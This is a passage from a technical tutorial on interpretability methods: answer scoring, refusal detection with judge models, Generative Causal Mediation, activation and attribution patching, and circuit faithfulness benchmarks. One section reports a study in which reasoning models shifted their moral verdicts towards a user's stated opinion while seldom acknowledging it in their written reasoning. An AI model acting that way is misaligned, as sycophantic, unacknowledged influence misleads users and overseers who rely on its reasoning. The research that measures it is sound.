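reweighted score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:")

No single score was best in every case for the largest GPT-3 model. The results are in percent correct, and the middle column uses the average log-probability per token.

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Average per token | Reweighted |
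|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (story continuations) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Reweighting was the best method, or tied for best, on 62.5% of the datasets with this model. It can change which items count as correct, but it doesn't change which components look important in a trace if both prompts of a pair use the same neutral lead-in. Patches do not affect the run with the neutral lead-in, so after taking logarithms, the division becomes subtraction of a constant, which cancels in the normalised effect.

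In a trace, a patch can raise the score just by changing the wording. If the listed answer is "whirlpool bath", a patch that moves probability to it from "bathtub" raises the score, although the model is no more likely to give a sensible reply. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's variants helps. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. This covers spelling, but not the many other ways of continuing the sentence.

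Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to bound the problem without listing every synonym. Competition can't change the model's choice if

1 − total probability of the listed answers < probability of the top answer − probability of the second

If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, so competition among synonyms could not have changed the model's choice. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, such competition could have changed at most 5% of predictions on each of three datasets. For models that did better when they saw the options, reweighting generally lowered accuracy.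 Some models without instruction tuning put more probability on the options when the prompt listed them, but performed worse.

So competition is a small problem for chat models that see the options and potentially a large one for free text. The bound needs recalculating in each patched run, because a patch can push probability away from the listed answers. It also covers only the choice between those answers, so the size of an effect can still depend on wording.

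### Refusal phrases and judge models

Researchers have often counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". This method counts "I'm sorry to hear that your bread didn't rise" as a refusal even when useful advice follows, and it misses "That is a question for your doctor". Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, warn that phrase matching can conflate style with refusal and so overestimate how often models refuse. They also saw replies that expressed hesitation but then answered the question.

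Simple matching is unreliable for other behaviours too. When Wang, Ma and colleagues compared methods for identifying the option chosen in a reply, string matching agreed with human labels only 55% of the time. A language model fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies reached 96% agreement, and using 1,000 labelled replies raised agreement to 99%.

The usual alternative is to have a judge model rate each reply, but the judge can reward features unrelated to the behaviour. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured how much an intervention reduced sycophancy by asking a judge whether the new reply pointed out more flaws than the original. A longer reply has more room for flaws, so an intervention that only made the model wordier might look like a success. The new reply also always came first, so a judge biased towards the first reply would inflate every score. Cutting both replies to the same length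 and swapping their order would test for these errors.

The judges agreed with one human annotator on 82% of replies for criticism and for fluency, 84% for refusal, 89% for relevance and 95% for verse, based on about 200 replies per rating. If the judge had classified half of the refusal sample as refusals, as seems likely, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the annotator agreed with about 73 of those 100 classifications, compared with about 95 of the 100 replies that the judge classified as non-refusals. The success rates for refusal based on this judge are therefore probably too high.

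### Generative Causal Mediation

Judging every patched reply would be slow, since a model can have over a thousand attention heads and patching each one requires a new reply to every prompt. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues developed Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) to rank heads with a score that needs no judge. The score extends the logit difference from two tokens to two whole responses.

1. **Write contrastive prompts.** There are three tasks, each with 50 pairs. For example, one prompt tells the model to answer "What is truth?" in prose, and the other tells it to answer in verse. For sycophancy, a user says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and asks for a critique. For refusal, a harmless request differs from a harmful one by a single token.
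2. **Generate a long response to each prompt** with greedy decoding. A judge first confirms that the behaviour is present in one response and absent from the other.
3. **Patch one head.** The model runs on the prose prompt, with the head's output copied from the verse prompt. In the terms used so far, the verse prompt is the selected prompt and the prose prompt is the reference prompt.
4. **Score both responses in the patched run.** The model does not write anything here. The researcher supplies each stored response and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

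   score = log P(verse response | prose prompt, head patched) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, head patched)

5. **Rank the heads** by their scores over the whole dataset, and select the top few percent.

In an invented example, the two responses have log-probabilities of −210 and −90 without a patch, a difference of −120. If patching one head changes them to −198 and −93, that head scores −105 and ranks above a head that scores −119. Subtracting the unpatched difference from each score would not change the ranking, because it is the same for every head. If each response were one token long, the score would be the ordinary logit difference.

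Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried two scores that needed less compute. One was attribution patching, and the other was a knockout, which set a head's output to zero instead of copying it from the other prompt.

To test the rankings, they steered the selected heads and let the model write freely. They used three steering methods, 12 fractions of heads from 1% to 100%, and 10 strengths, on Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. A reply counted as a success only if the judge gave it the top rating for the behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. They compared heads chosen by GCM with heads chosen at random or by probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a head's activation which kind of prompt and response the model has processed. It can find heads that contain this information even if they don't influence the output.

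| How the heads were chosen | Average steering success |
|---|---|
| GCM with activation patching | 0.40 |
| GCM with attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.27 |
| GCM with knockouts | 0.26 |

Activation patching outperforms probes on average, but not in every setting. When Qwen had to write verse and steering replaced each selected head's output with its average on verse prompts, probes scored 0.45 and activation patching 0.20. When steering instead added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, activation patching scored 0.28 and probes 0.17 on the same task. The averages across settings understate how much the methods differ when only a small fraction of the heads is steered, because they include settings that steer all the heads, where every selection method gives the same result.

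Successful steering does not show that the model normally relies on the steered heads, because many other sets of heads may produce the same behaviour when steered strongly enough. On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, and steering all heads at once sometimes worked as well as steering the selected ones. On new prompts from other datasets, success rates ranged from 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

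### Length and the limits of a fixed response

GCM adds up log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so responses of unequal length can distort its score. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report responses of about 128 tokens, but some of their printed examples are shorter, and verse tends to be shorter than prose. Suppose the verse has 40 tokens, the prose has 128, and a patch damages the model, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1. The verse loses 4.0 and the prose loses 12.8, so the score rises by 8.8 and the patch seems to promote verse. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens would leave the score unchanged.

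But averaging dilutes behaviour that depends on a few tokens. If a patch raises one decisive word's log-probability by 3, the average changes by 0.3 in a ten-token response but only by 0.03 in a hundred-token one. In the GPT-3 results above, averaging helped greatly on HellaSwag and hurt on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it helps partly because long strings are unlikely whatever the question, and dividing by length roughly corrects for this, much as their own score does. For a trace, it is safest to generate responses of equal length. Where that is impossible, researchers can compute both the summed and averaged scores and look closely at the heads whose rank changes.

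Even with equal lengths, a fixed response leaves out several things:

- **Other responses of the same kind.** A patch can make verse more likely in general without favouring the stored poem. This is surface form competition between whole texts. Several different responses per prompt would reduce the problem.
- **The effect of early words on later ones.** After three lines of verse, a fourth is likely whatever the prompt asked for, because the model can copy the style from the response itself. The first tokens may therefore carry most of the signal.
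- **What the model would actually write.** In the invented example, the patched model still prefers the prose response by 105 in log-probability. The head has moved the score a long way towards verse, but the model would almost certainly go on writing prose.
- **Damage.** The supplied text is always fluent, so the score does not show whether the patched model would produce nonsense on its own.

### Behavioural counterfactuals in reasoning models

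Fixing the response and changing only the prompt also lets researchers compare the model's predictions at every position. Two freely written replies can't be compared this way, because their wording soon differs and their positions no longer correspond. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study models that reason in writing before they answer.

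The models read accounts of real moral disputes and judged whether each account's author was in the wrong. In half of the runs, the prompt added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search followed by manual reading found that the written reasoning mentioned the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses, although the search may have missed some mentions.

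Im and colleagues then ran each stored response under both prompts and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions, averaged over the response. To find out where the difference came from, they trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. The most important edits were on the final question and on "filler" such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation.

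The trained edits are not the model's own activations, so Im and colleagues tested these locations with ordinary activation patching. Their normalised effect, which they call recovery, is the share of the KL gap that a patch closes.

Of the two token groups, the filler tokens were more effective to patch in Gemma, recovering 11.4%, and the question was more effective in DeepSeek, recovering 11.3%. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. As a control, Im and colleagues patched the same number of random tokens, and the chosen groups recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much.

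The control makes it unlikely that patching an arbitrary set of the same number of tokens would have done as well. The comparison is fair only if the random tokens also come after the suggestion, since patching earlier ones has no effect. More than 80% of the gap remained after patching. The 19% recovered includes changes of wording, such as "determine" instead of "choose", so it does not mean that 19% of the changed verdicts would change back. The evidence comes from one dataset and one suggestion.

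Activations closer to a target do not guarantee behaviour closer to it. When Im and colleagues trained the editing network to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its predictions, it matched the activations better but the output worse. Recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4% in DeepSeek and could be negative in Gemma.

### Validating a proxy

A researcher can test a proxy before running a full trace, and again afterwards:

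1. **Define the behaviour and label outputs by hand.** Take 100 to 200 replies to both kinds of prompt, with high, middling and low proxy scores. Two people label them without seeing the scores or the prompt condition, and the category "incoherent" should be available.
2. **Correlate the proxy with the labels.** For a yes-or-no label, a useful measure is how often a reply with the behaviour scores higher than one without it, where 50% is chance. Calculate this separately for selected and reference prompts. A proxy that only detects which prompt the model received will do well on the mixed set and fail within each half.
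3. **Read the disagreements.** Sort them by cause, such as a shared first token, an unlisted wording, an apology before a helpful answer, or length. If one cause accounts for many of them, change the proxy and test it on new replies.
4. **Repeat the labelling on patched outputs.** Let the patched model write freely, and include patches with strong, weak and negative effects as well as patches of random components.
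5. **Compare the rankings.** For a handful of components, measure how much each patch changes the rate of the behaviour according to the human labels, and check that the proxy puts the components in a similar order.

The fourth step is easy to skip, and it can overturn the result. Suppose that a phrase matcher counts every reply without an apology as a helpful answer, and that a patch makes a quarter of the replies incoherent. The numbers are invented:

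| Out of 100 replies | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, by hand | 60 | 40 |
| Refusal, by hand | 40 | 35 |
| Incoherent, by hand | 0 | 25 |
| Helpful, by phrase matching | 60 | 65 |

The matcher was perfect on normal text. On patched text, it reports a small rise in helpfulness where there was a large fall.

Published studies cover parts of this procedure. Gao and colleagues had two annotators label 180 replies without knowing the condition, and a third settle disagreements. The replies came from every combination of model, behaviour and steering strength, so the check included altered outputs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues checked their judges against human labels and their ranking of heads against steering results. They did not compare the response-probability score with human labels on patched outputs, so how well the score tracks the effect of a single head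 is unknown.

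## Running the trace and reading effect sizes

Once researchers have fixed the prompt pairs and the metric, they can run the trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with coarse patches and refining from there. A full trace has six steps:

1. Run both prompts of every pair without patching, and check that m differs by more than the chosen minimum and in the expected direction. A good average can hide pairs that fail. For example, GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of the prompts correctly in Zhang and Nanda's 145 pairs of facts. A pair can have a usable gap even when the model gets an answer wrong, so the researcher has to check the gap itself.
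2. Try two patches with known results. Copying the residual stream at every position of one layer must give a normalised effect of 1, and copying it at a position before the prompts diverge must give 0. Any other result points to a bug, such as misaligned tokens.
3. Patch the residual stream at each layer and position. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, this takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs.
4. Where the effect appears, moves or fades, patch the outputs of attention and MLP layers, then single heads or neurons. Patching every head at every position would take 2,160 runs per pair, so narrowing the search first saves a lot of time.
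5. Use path patching to find out which components affect each other directly. If heads A and B both matter, A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads from A and adjusts the result. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases.
6. Repeat the trace in the other direction, because denoising and noising can find different components.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies an activation from the selected prompt into the reference run and tests whether this restores the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether this breaks the behaviour. The effect of noising is the share of the gap in the metric m between the two prompts that the patch removes: (m selected − m patched) / (m selected − m reference).

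*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains the difference with an invented circuit. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Each component has the value 1 on the selected prompt and 0 on the reference prompt. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
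| Denoise A or B alone | C stays 0, so the trace misses A and B | C becomes 1, so the trace finds A and B |
| Denoise C | output restored | output restored |
| Noise A or B alone | C becomes 0, so the trace finds A and B | C stays 1, so the trace misses A and B |
| Noise C | output broken | output broken |

If denoising a component restores the behaviour, researchers call the component "sufficient". This means sufficient in the reference run, where everything the two prompts share is still in place and all later layers work normally, so the component might not be able to do the task alone. If noising a component breaks the behaviour, they call it "necessary", which means that nothing else in the selected run made up for the change. In the OR circuit, neither A nor B is necessary in this sense, although the model uses both.

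Restoring a late component can also be sufficient to recover a behaviour even when earlier components do most of the computation. In the guide's "Nobel Peace" example, when both words change, noising identifies the head that copies "Nobel", the neuron and the word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring the neuron recovers the behaviour without the head.

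The two directions can be compared numerically. Let f(A, B) be the metric for given values of A and B:

- denoising effect of A = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)
- noising effect of A = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)
- noising minus denoising = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The last line measures the interaction between A and B. It is 1 for the AND circuit, −1 for the OR circuit, and 0 if their effects add. In a real model, B stands for everything else that differs between the prompts. A component with a larger effect under noising than under denoising probably depends on other components, and one with a larger effect under denoising probably has a substitute.

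Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this contrast to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit in both directions and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections will appear in only one circuit and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues report that OR connections typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND connections often join paths that perform different functions needed for the task.

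### Backup components

Backup heads, such as those that take over when the name movers fail, form a partial OR circuit, because they usually replace only some of the lost contribution. The guide cites a study of this "Hydra effect" in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and its backups replace 70% of that, noising the head lowers m by only 0.9, so it ranks below a head that adds 1.2 and has no backup.

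A researcher who suspects that a head has backups can noise it together with the possible backups. If the joint drop is much larger than the sum of the separate drops, the heads were compensating for each other. Path patching from the head to the output also helps by measuring the head's direct contribution while holding later heads fixed.

Automated searches have the same difficulty. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) tested its algorithm on a tiny transformer with two heads that form an OR circuit. The algorithm goes through the components and removes each one that seems unnecessary for the output. It removed the first head because the second was still working, and then had to keep the second. Which of the two equivalent heads ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search.

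### Patching several layers at once

The opposite problem arises when researchers patch several components together. Meng and colleagues restored a window of adjacent MLP layers, centred on each layer in turn, and plotted the joint effect at the central layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer in the window separately and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer trace had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

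Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. Using probability as the metric can also contribute, because two layers that each raise a low probability slightly can together raise it much more when their effects on the log-odds add up. The metric is probably not the whole explanation, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the combinations of metric, corruption and window size they tested.

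Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using prompts that test for gender bias. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using multi-layer windows only if the single-layer effects are small. A peak from a five-layer window locates the effect only to within those five layers, so it is weak evidence about the middle layer.

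### Normalising and averaging

A pair with a small gap can also distort the average over all pairs. Suppose that a researcher patches the same head in two pairs:

| Pair | Gap in m | Change in m after the patch | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.13 |

The mean of the two ratios is 1.13, which suggests that the head restores the behaviour completely, but the ratio of the means is 1.2 / 4.1, or 0.29. Most of the mean ratio comes from the second pair, even though that pair barely distinguishes the two answers.

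Adding more pairs does not reliably solve this. Suppose 99 pairs resemble the first one, each with an effect of 0.25, and one pair has a gap of 0.02 and a change of 0.4. The mean of ratios is then 0.45, while the ratio of means stays at 0.25. A pair with a negative gap is worse because it reverses the sign of the effect.

The ratio of means weights each pair by its gap, so pairs with a strong preference count more. This is usually better than letting the weakest pairs dominate, but it can hide a different mechanism in pairs with small gaps. Reporting the ratio of means and plotting the individual effects is sensible even with a minimum gap. The plot also shows when effects cancel, such as when a head has an effect of 0.4 on half the pairs and −0.4 on the rest.

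In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues found the same problem in scores for whole circuits. They divided the circuit's gap by the full model's gap and measured how far the result was from 1, so a perfect score was 0. For one sentence testing subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27, but the score rose to around 80 when they added more connections. Extreme scores mostly came from sentences where the full model's gap was near zero. The absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so the extreme scores did not mean the circuit had failed badly.

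### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as each activation changes.

Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and let δ be the copied activation minus a. Let M(a) be the metric when the component has activation a and everything before it stays as it was. Then:

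- exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)
- attribution estimate = δ · gradient of M at a

The dot means multiplying each entry of δ by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds over the whole patch, so it is exact if M changes linearly between the two activations. Estimating the effects of every component in the model takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

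He found the estimate decent for small activations such as head outputs and poor for large ones such as the residual stream. He advises using it to draw up a shortlist and then patching the shortlisted components properly. Missing an important component is therefore worse than including an unimportant one, because patching the shortlist can only correct the second mistake.

### Why saturation hides a component

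A saturated metric has almost no slope, so attribution patching can miss a large effect. Suppose the metric is the answer's probability, which is 0.999 on the selected prompt. If noising a component lowers the answer's log-odds by 8, the probability falls to 0.251. The slope of probability with respect to log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.001 at p = 0.999. Attribution patching therefore estimates a fall of 8 × 0.001 = 0.008, but the true fall is 0.748. Using the logit difference as the metric would mostly remove this error.

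Integrated gradients reduce the problem by measuring the slope at several points along the way from a to a + δ:

estimate = δ · average gradient of M at points between a and a + δ

In the example, the average slope at the midpoints of five equal steps is 0.095, which gives a fall of 0.76. With enough points, the estimate equals the exact effect, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. But each component then needs its own path, which removes most of the saving in compute.

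Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov developed a version that takes less compute. It moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and multiplies each component's total change by its average gradient along the way. Because all components now change together, a component's score can differ from the effect of patching it alone. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, is an OR circuit like the one Conmy and colleagues tested. When x and y are both 1, the slope for each is 0, and noising either one alone has no effect. If both move to 0 together, the slope for each is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The method finds both inputs, but its scores do not estimate the effect of patching either one alone.

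The choice of path also matters. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection in GPT-2 on the John and Mary task and found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. The metric does not change on these flat stretches, so they are not errors in themselves, but they use up gradient calculations that are needed elsewhere. The paper's method avoids them by using the gradient to choose each step. Across six datasets, it improved the faithfulness of the resulting circuits by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods.

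Wu and colleagues correct a different weakness, which is that integrated gradients weight the gradient evenly along the path, even though a component's activation may change unevenly as the input moves at a steady rate. Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path and stays constant in the second, while its gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1, giving a score of 1. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each stage by the change in activation at that stage, giving 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.

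### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a second-order correction, which takes into account how fast the slope itself changes along the patch:

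corrected estimate = δ · gradient + ½ δ · (H δ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing the product H δ takes only one more backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix. A five-step version divides the patch into five parts and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
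| GPT-2, John and Mary task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

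Over all 14 combinations, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. The corrections worked well on the John and Mary task in most models, but even the best one left errors of 32% to 64% on facts. These errors are puzzling for integrated gradients, because that method should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Pythia-410M, its error was still 18.8% with about 40 points, so too few points cannot be the only cause. The metric was the right token's log-probability, which levels off as the model nears certainty, and the errors might be smaller with the logit difference.

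Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher looks at. On the John and Mary task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked seventh under exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In the saturated example above, the score is about 4, far above the 0.3 threshold. The one-step correction still estimates a fall of only 0.04, so a flagged component is best checked with a real patch.

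Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to correct other estimates too. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of neurons, spread evenly from the lowest to the highest estimates, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It spends the rest of its budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per MLP layer and the logit difference as the metric, it reduced the average error by these amounts, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates:

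| Model | John and Mary task | Facts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The remaining error was about 0.6% to 1.3% of the summed effects. This figure is not comparable with Zhang and Wang's percentages, because it covers all neurons in a layer and was calculated after replacing the largest estimates with exact values. The sample had to be spread out, because the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks when the researchers calculated the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

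One correction estimates each head's typical error from earlier prompts and applies it to later ones. On facts, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5, it increased the error by 52%. A correction learned on some prompts therefore needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

In some models, the estimates from attribution patching may have no clear relation to the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.089 and not statistically significant. For changes to a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but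 exact patching found a negative effect. A researcher working with a new model should therefore run exact patching on a random sample of components as well as the top of the shortlist, because only the random sample can show how much the shortlist misses.

### How much results vary between pairs

Even exact patching gives a different answer for each pair. To measure how much this matters for circuits found with gradient methods, Wu and colleagues tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 pairs from about 10,000, found a circuit with each set, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. Circuits found with conductance overlapped as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more, so part of the instability came from the scoring method rather than the data.

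Wording made a larger difference. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. An average over both groups could describe a circuit that the model never uses as a whole, so it is better to trace each template separately before combining results.

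The number of pairs needed depends on how much the effect varies. Suppose that a head has a mean normalised effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between pairs. The 95% interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 × 0.3 / √n, where n is the number of independent pairs:

| Pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

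With 25 pairs, the researcher cannot tell whether this head helps at all. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for the John and Mary task, where templates make new pairs easy to generate, and 145 pairs for factual recall. A reader can reasonably expect a few hundred pairs from a templated study and about a hundred from one with handwritten prompts, with an interval for every effect behind the conclusions. Zhang and Wang's estimates stabilised after 10 to 15 prompts, but they were averaging the benefit of a correction over many components, and that average varies less than the effect of one head.

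A bootstrap gives the interval for a ratio of means without a formula. The researcher randomly draws as many pairs as the dataset contains, with replacement, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researcher should draw a pair and its copy with the names swapped together, because they are not independent. If the claim is about a task and not one template, the researcher should draw whole templates. Five templates will then give a wide interval, however many sentences each contains. To compare two heads, the researcher calculates the difference between their effects on each redrawn set, because both effects may rise and fall with the same pairs.

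Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations picks out heads whose effects are unusually large compared with those of other heads, but it doesn't measure how precisely the study estimated those effects. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against zero with 95% intervals would flag about seven by chance even if none had any effect. Choosing the heads with the largest measured effects also favours those whose effects were inflated by chance, so the effect sizes should be measured on prompt pairs that weren't used to choose the heads.

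## Testing whether the located components reproduce the behaviour

A trace usually measures components one at a time, so it does not show whether the highest-ranked ones can produce the behaviour together. Backup heads and interactions between layers make their combined effect hard to predict from their separate effects. Researchers therefore treat the highest-ranked components as a circuit, replace the activations in the rest of the model, and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains.

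### From a ranked list to a circuit

A circuit can be a set of components or a set of edges, which are connections between components. Each edge represents what one component contributes, through the residual stream, to the input of one later component. As in path patching, researchers can replace this contribution without changing what the first component passes to other components.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build a circuit of n edges from a ranking. The simpler takes the n edges with the highest scores, but these may not form an unbroken path from the prompt to the output. The other is a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into the circuit built so far.

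The researcher also has to decide whether to keep edges with strongly negative scores. Selecting the edges with the highest scores keeps those that help the model give the answer. Selecting by absolute value also keeps those that strongly work against it, such as edges from the negative name movers in the John and Mary task. A circuit selected by score should do the task better, while one selected by absolute value should behave more like the full model.

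### Calculating faithfulness

The usual test runs the model on the selected prompt, lets the circuit compute normally, and replaces everything outside it with activations from the reference prompt. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (m circuit − m empty) / (m model − m empty)

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" is the circuit with no components, so every activation is replaced. If the replacements come from the reference prompt, the empty circuit gives the same output as the model on that prompt. The formula then has the same form as the normalised effect of a patch.

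The first two rows below use the rounded values for the John and Mary pair, and the three circuits after them are invented:

| What the model keeps | m | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.3 | 1 |
| Nothing | −3.2 | 0 |
| Most heads that help and most that oppose | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Only heads that help | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Mainly heads that lower "Mary" | −4.5 | −0.2 |

A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because it leaves out components that suppress that answer. Such a circuit is no more faithful than one that scores the same distance below 1. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

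Copying the circuit's activations from the selected prompt into the reference run does not show that the circuit's own connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour, because the copied information can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Before 2025, most studies of circuit-finding methods used only one or two tasks and models, each with its own version of the score. Mueller and colleagues developed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make the methods comparable. One of its two tracks tests circuits, on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It fixes the reference prompts for every item, because a different reference prompt would change what the circuit has to do. These are examples of its pairs:

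| Task | Selected prompt and answer | Reference prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Nick and John are at a car dealership, and Nick offers a nail to: "John" | John offers the nail instead: "Nick" |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" 91 | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" 71 |
| Colour questions | The prompt says salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour; pink is option D | Pink is option C |
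| ARC (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?" with options A to D: D | The same options with labels 1 to 4: 4 |

ARC questions follow no common template, so MIB changes only the order or labels of the options. A circuit could leave out the components the model uses to recall how tigers get their stripes and still get a high score, because the reference run would supply their outputs. High faithfulness on ARC is evidence about how the model connects an answer to its label, but much weaker evidence about its scientific knowledge.

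MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways:

- **CPR**, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding the components that help.
- **CMD**, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. The best value is 0, so it rewards behaving like the full model.

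If a method's circuits recovered nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them, its CMD would be 0.75 and its CPR 0.25. Random circuits in GPT-2 small got exactly these scores on the indirect-object task. The table gives the CMD of several methods:

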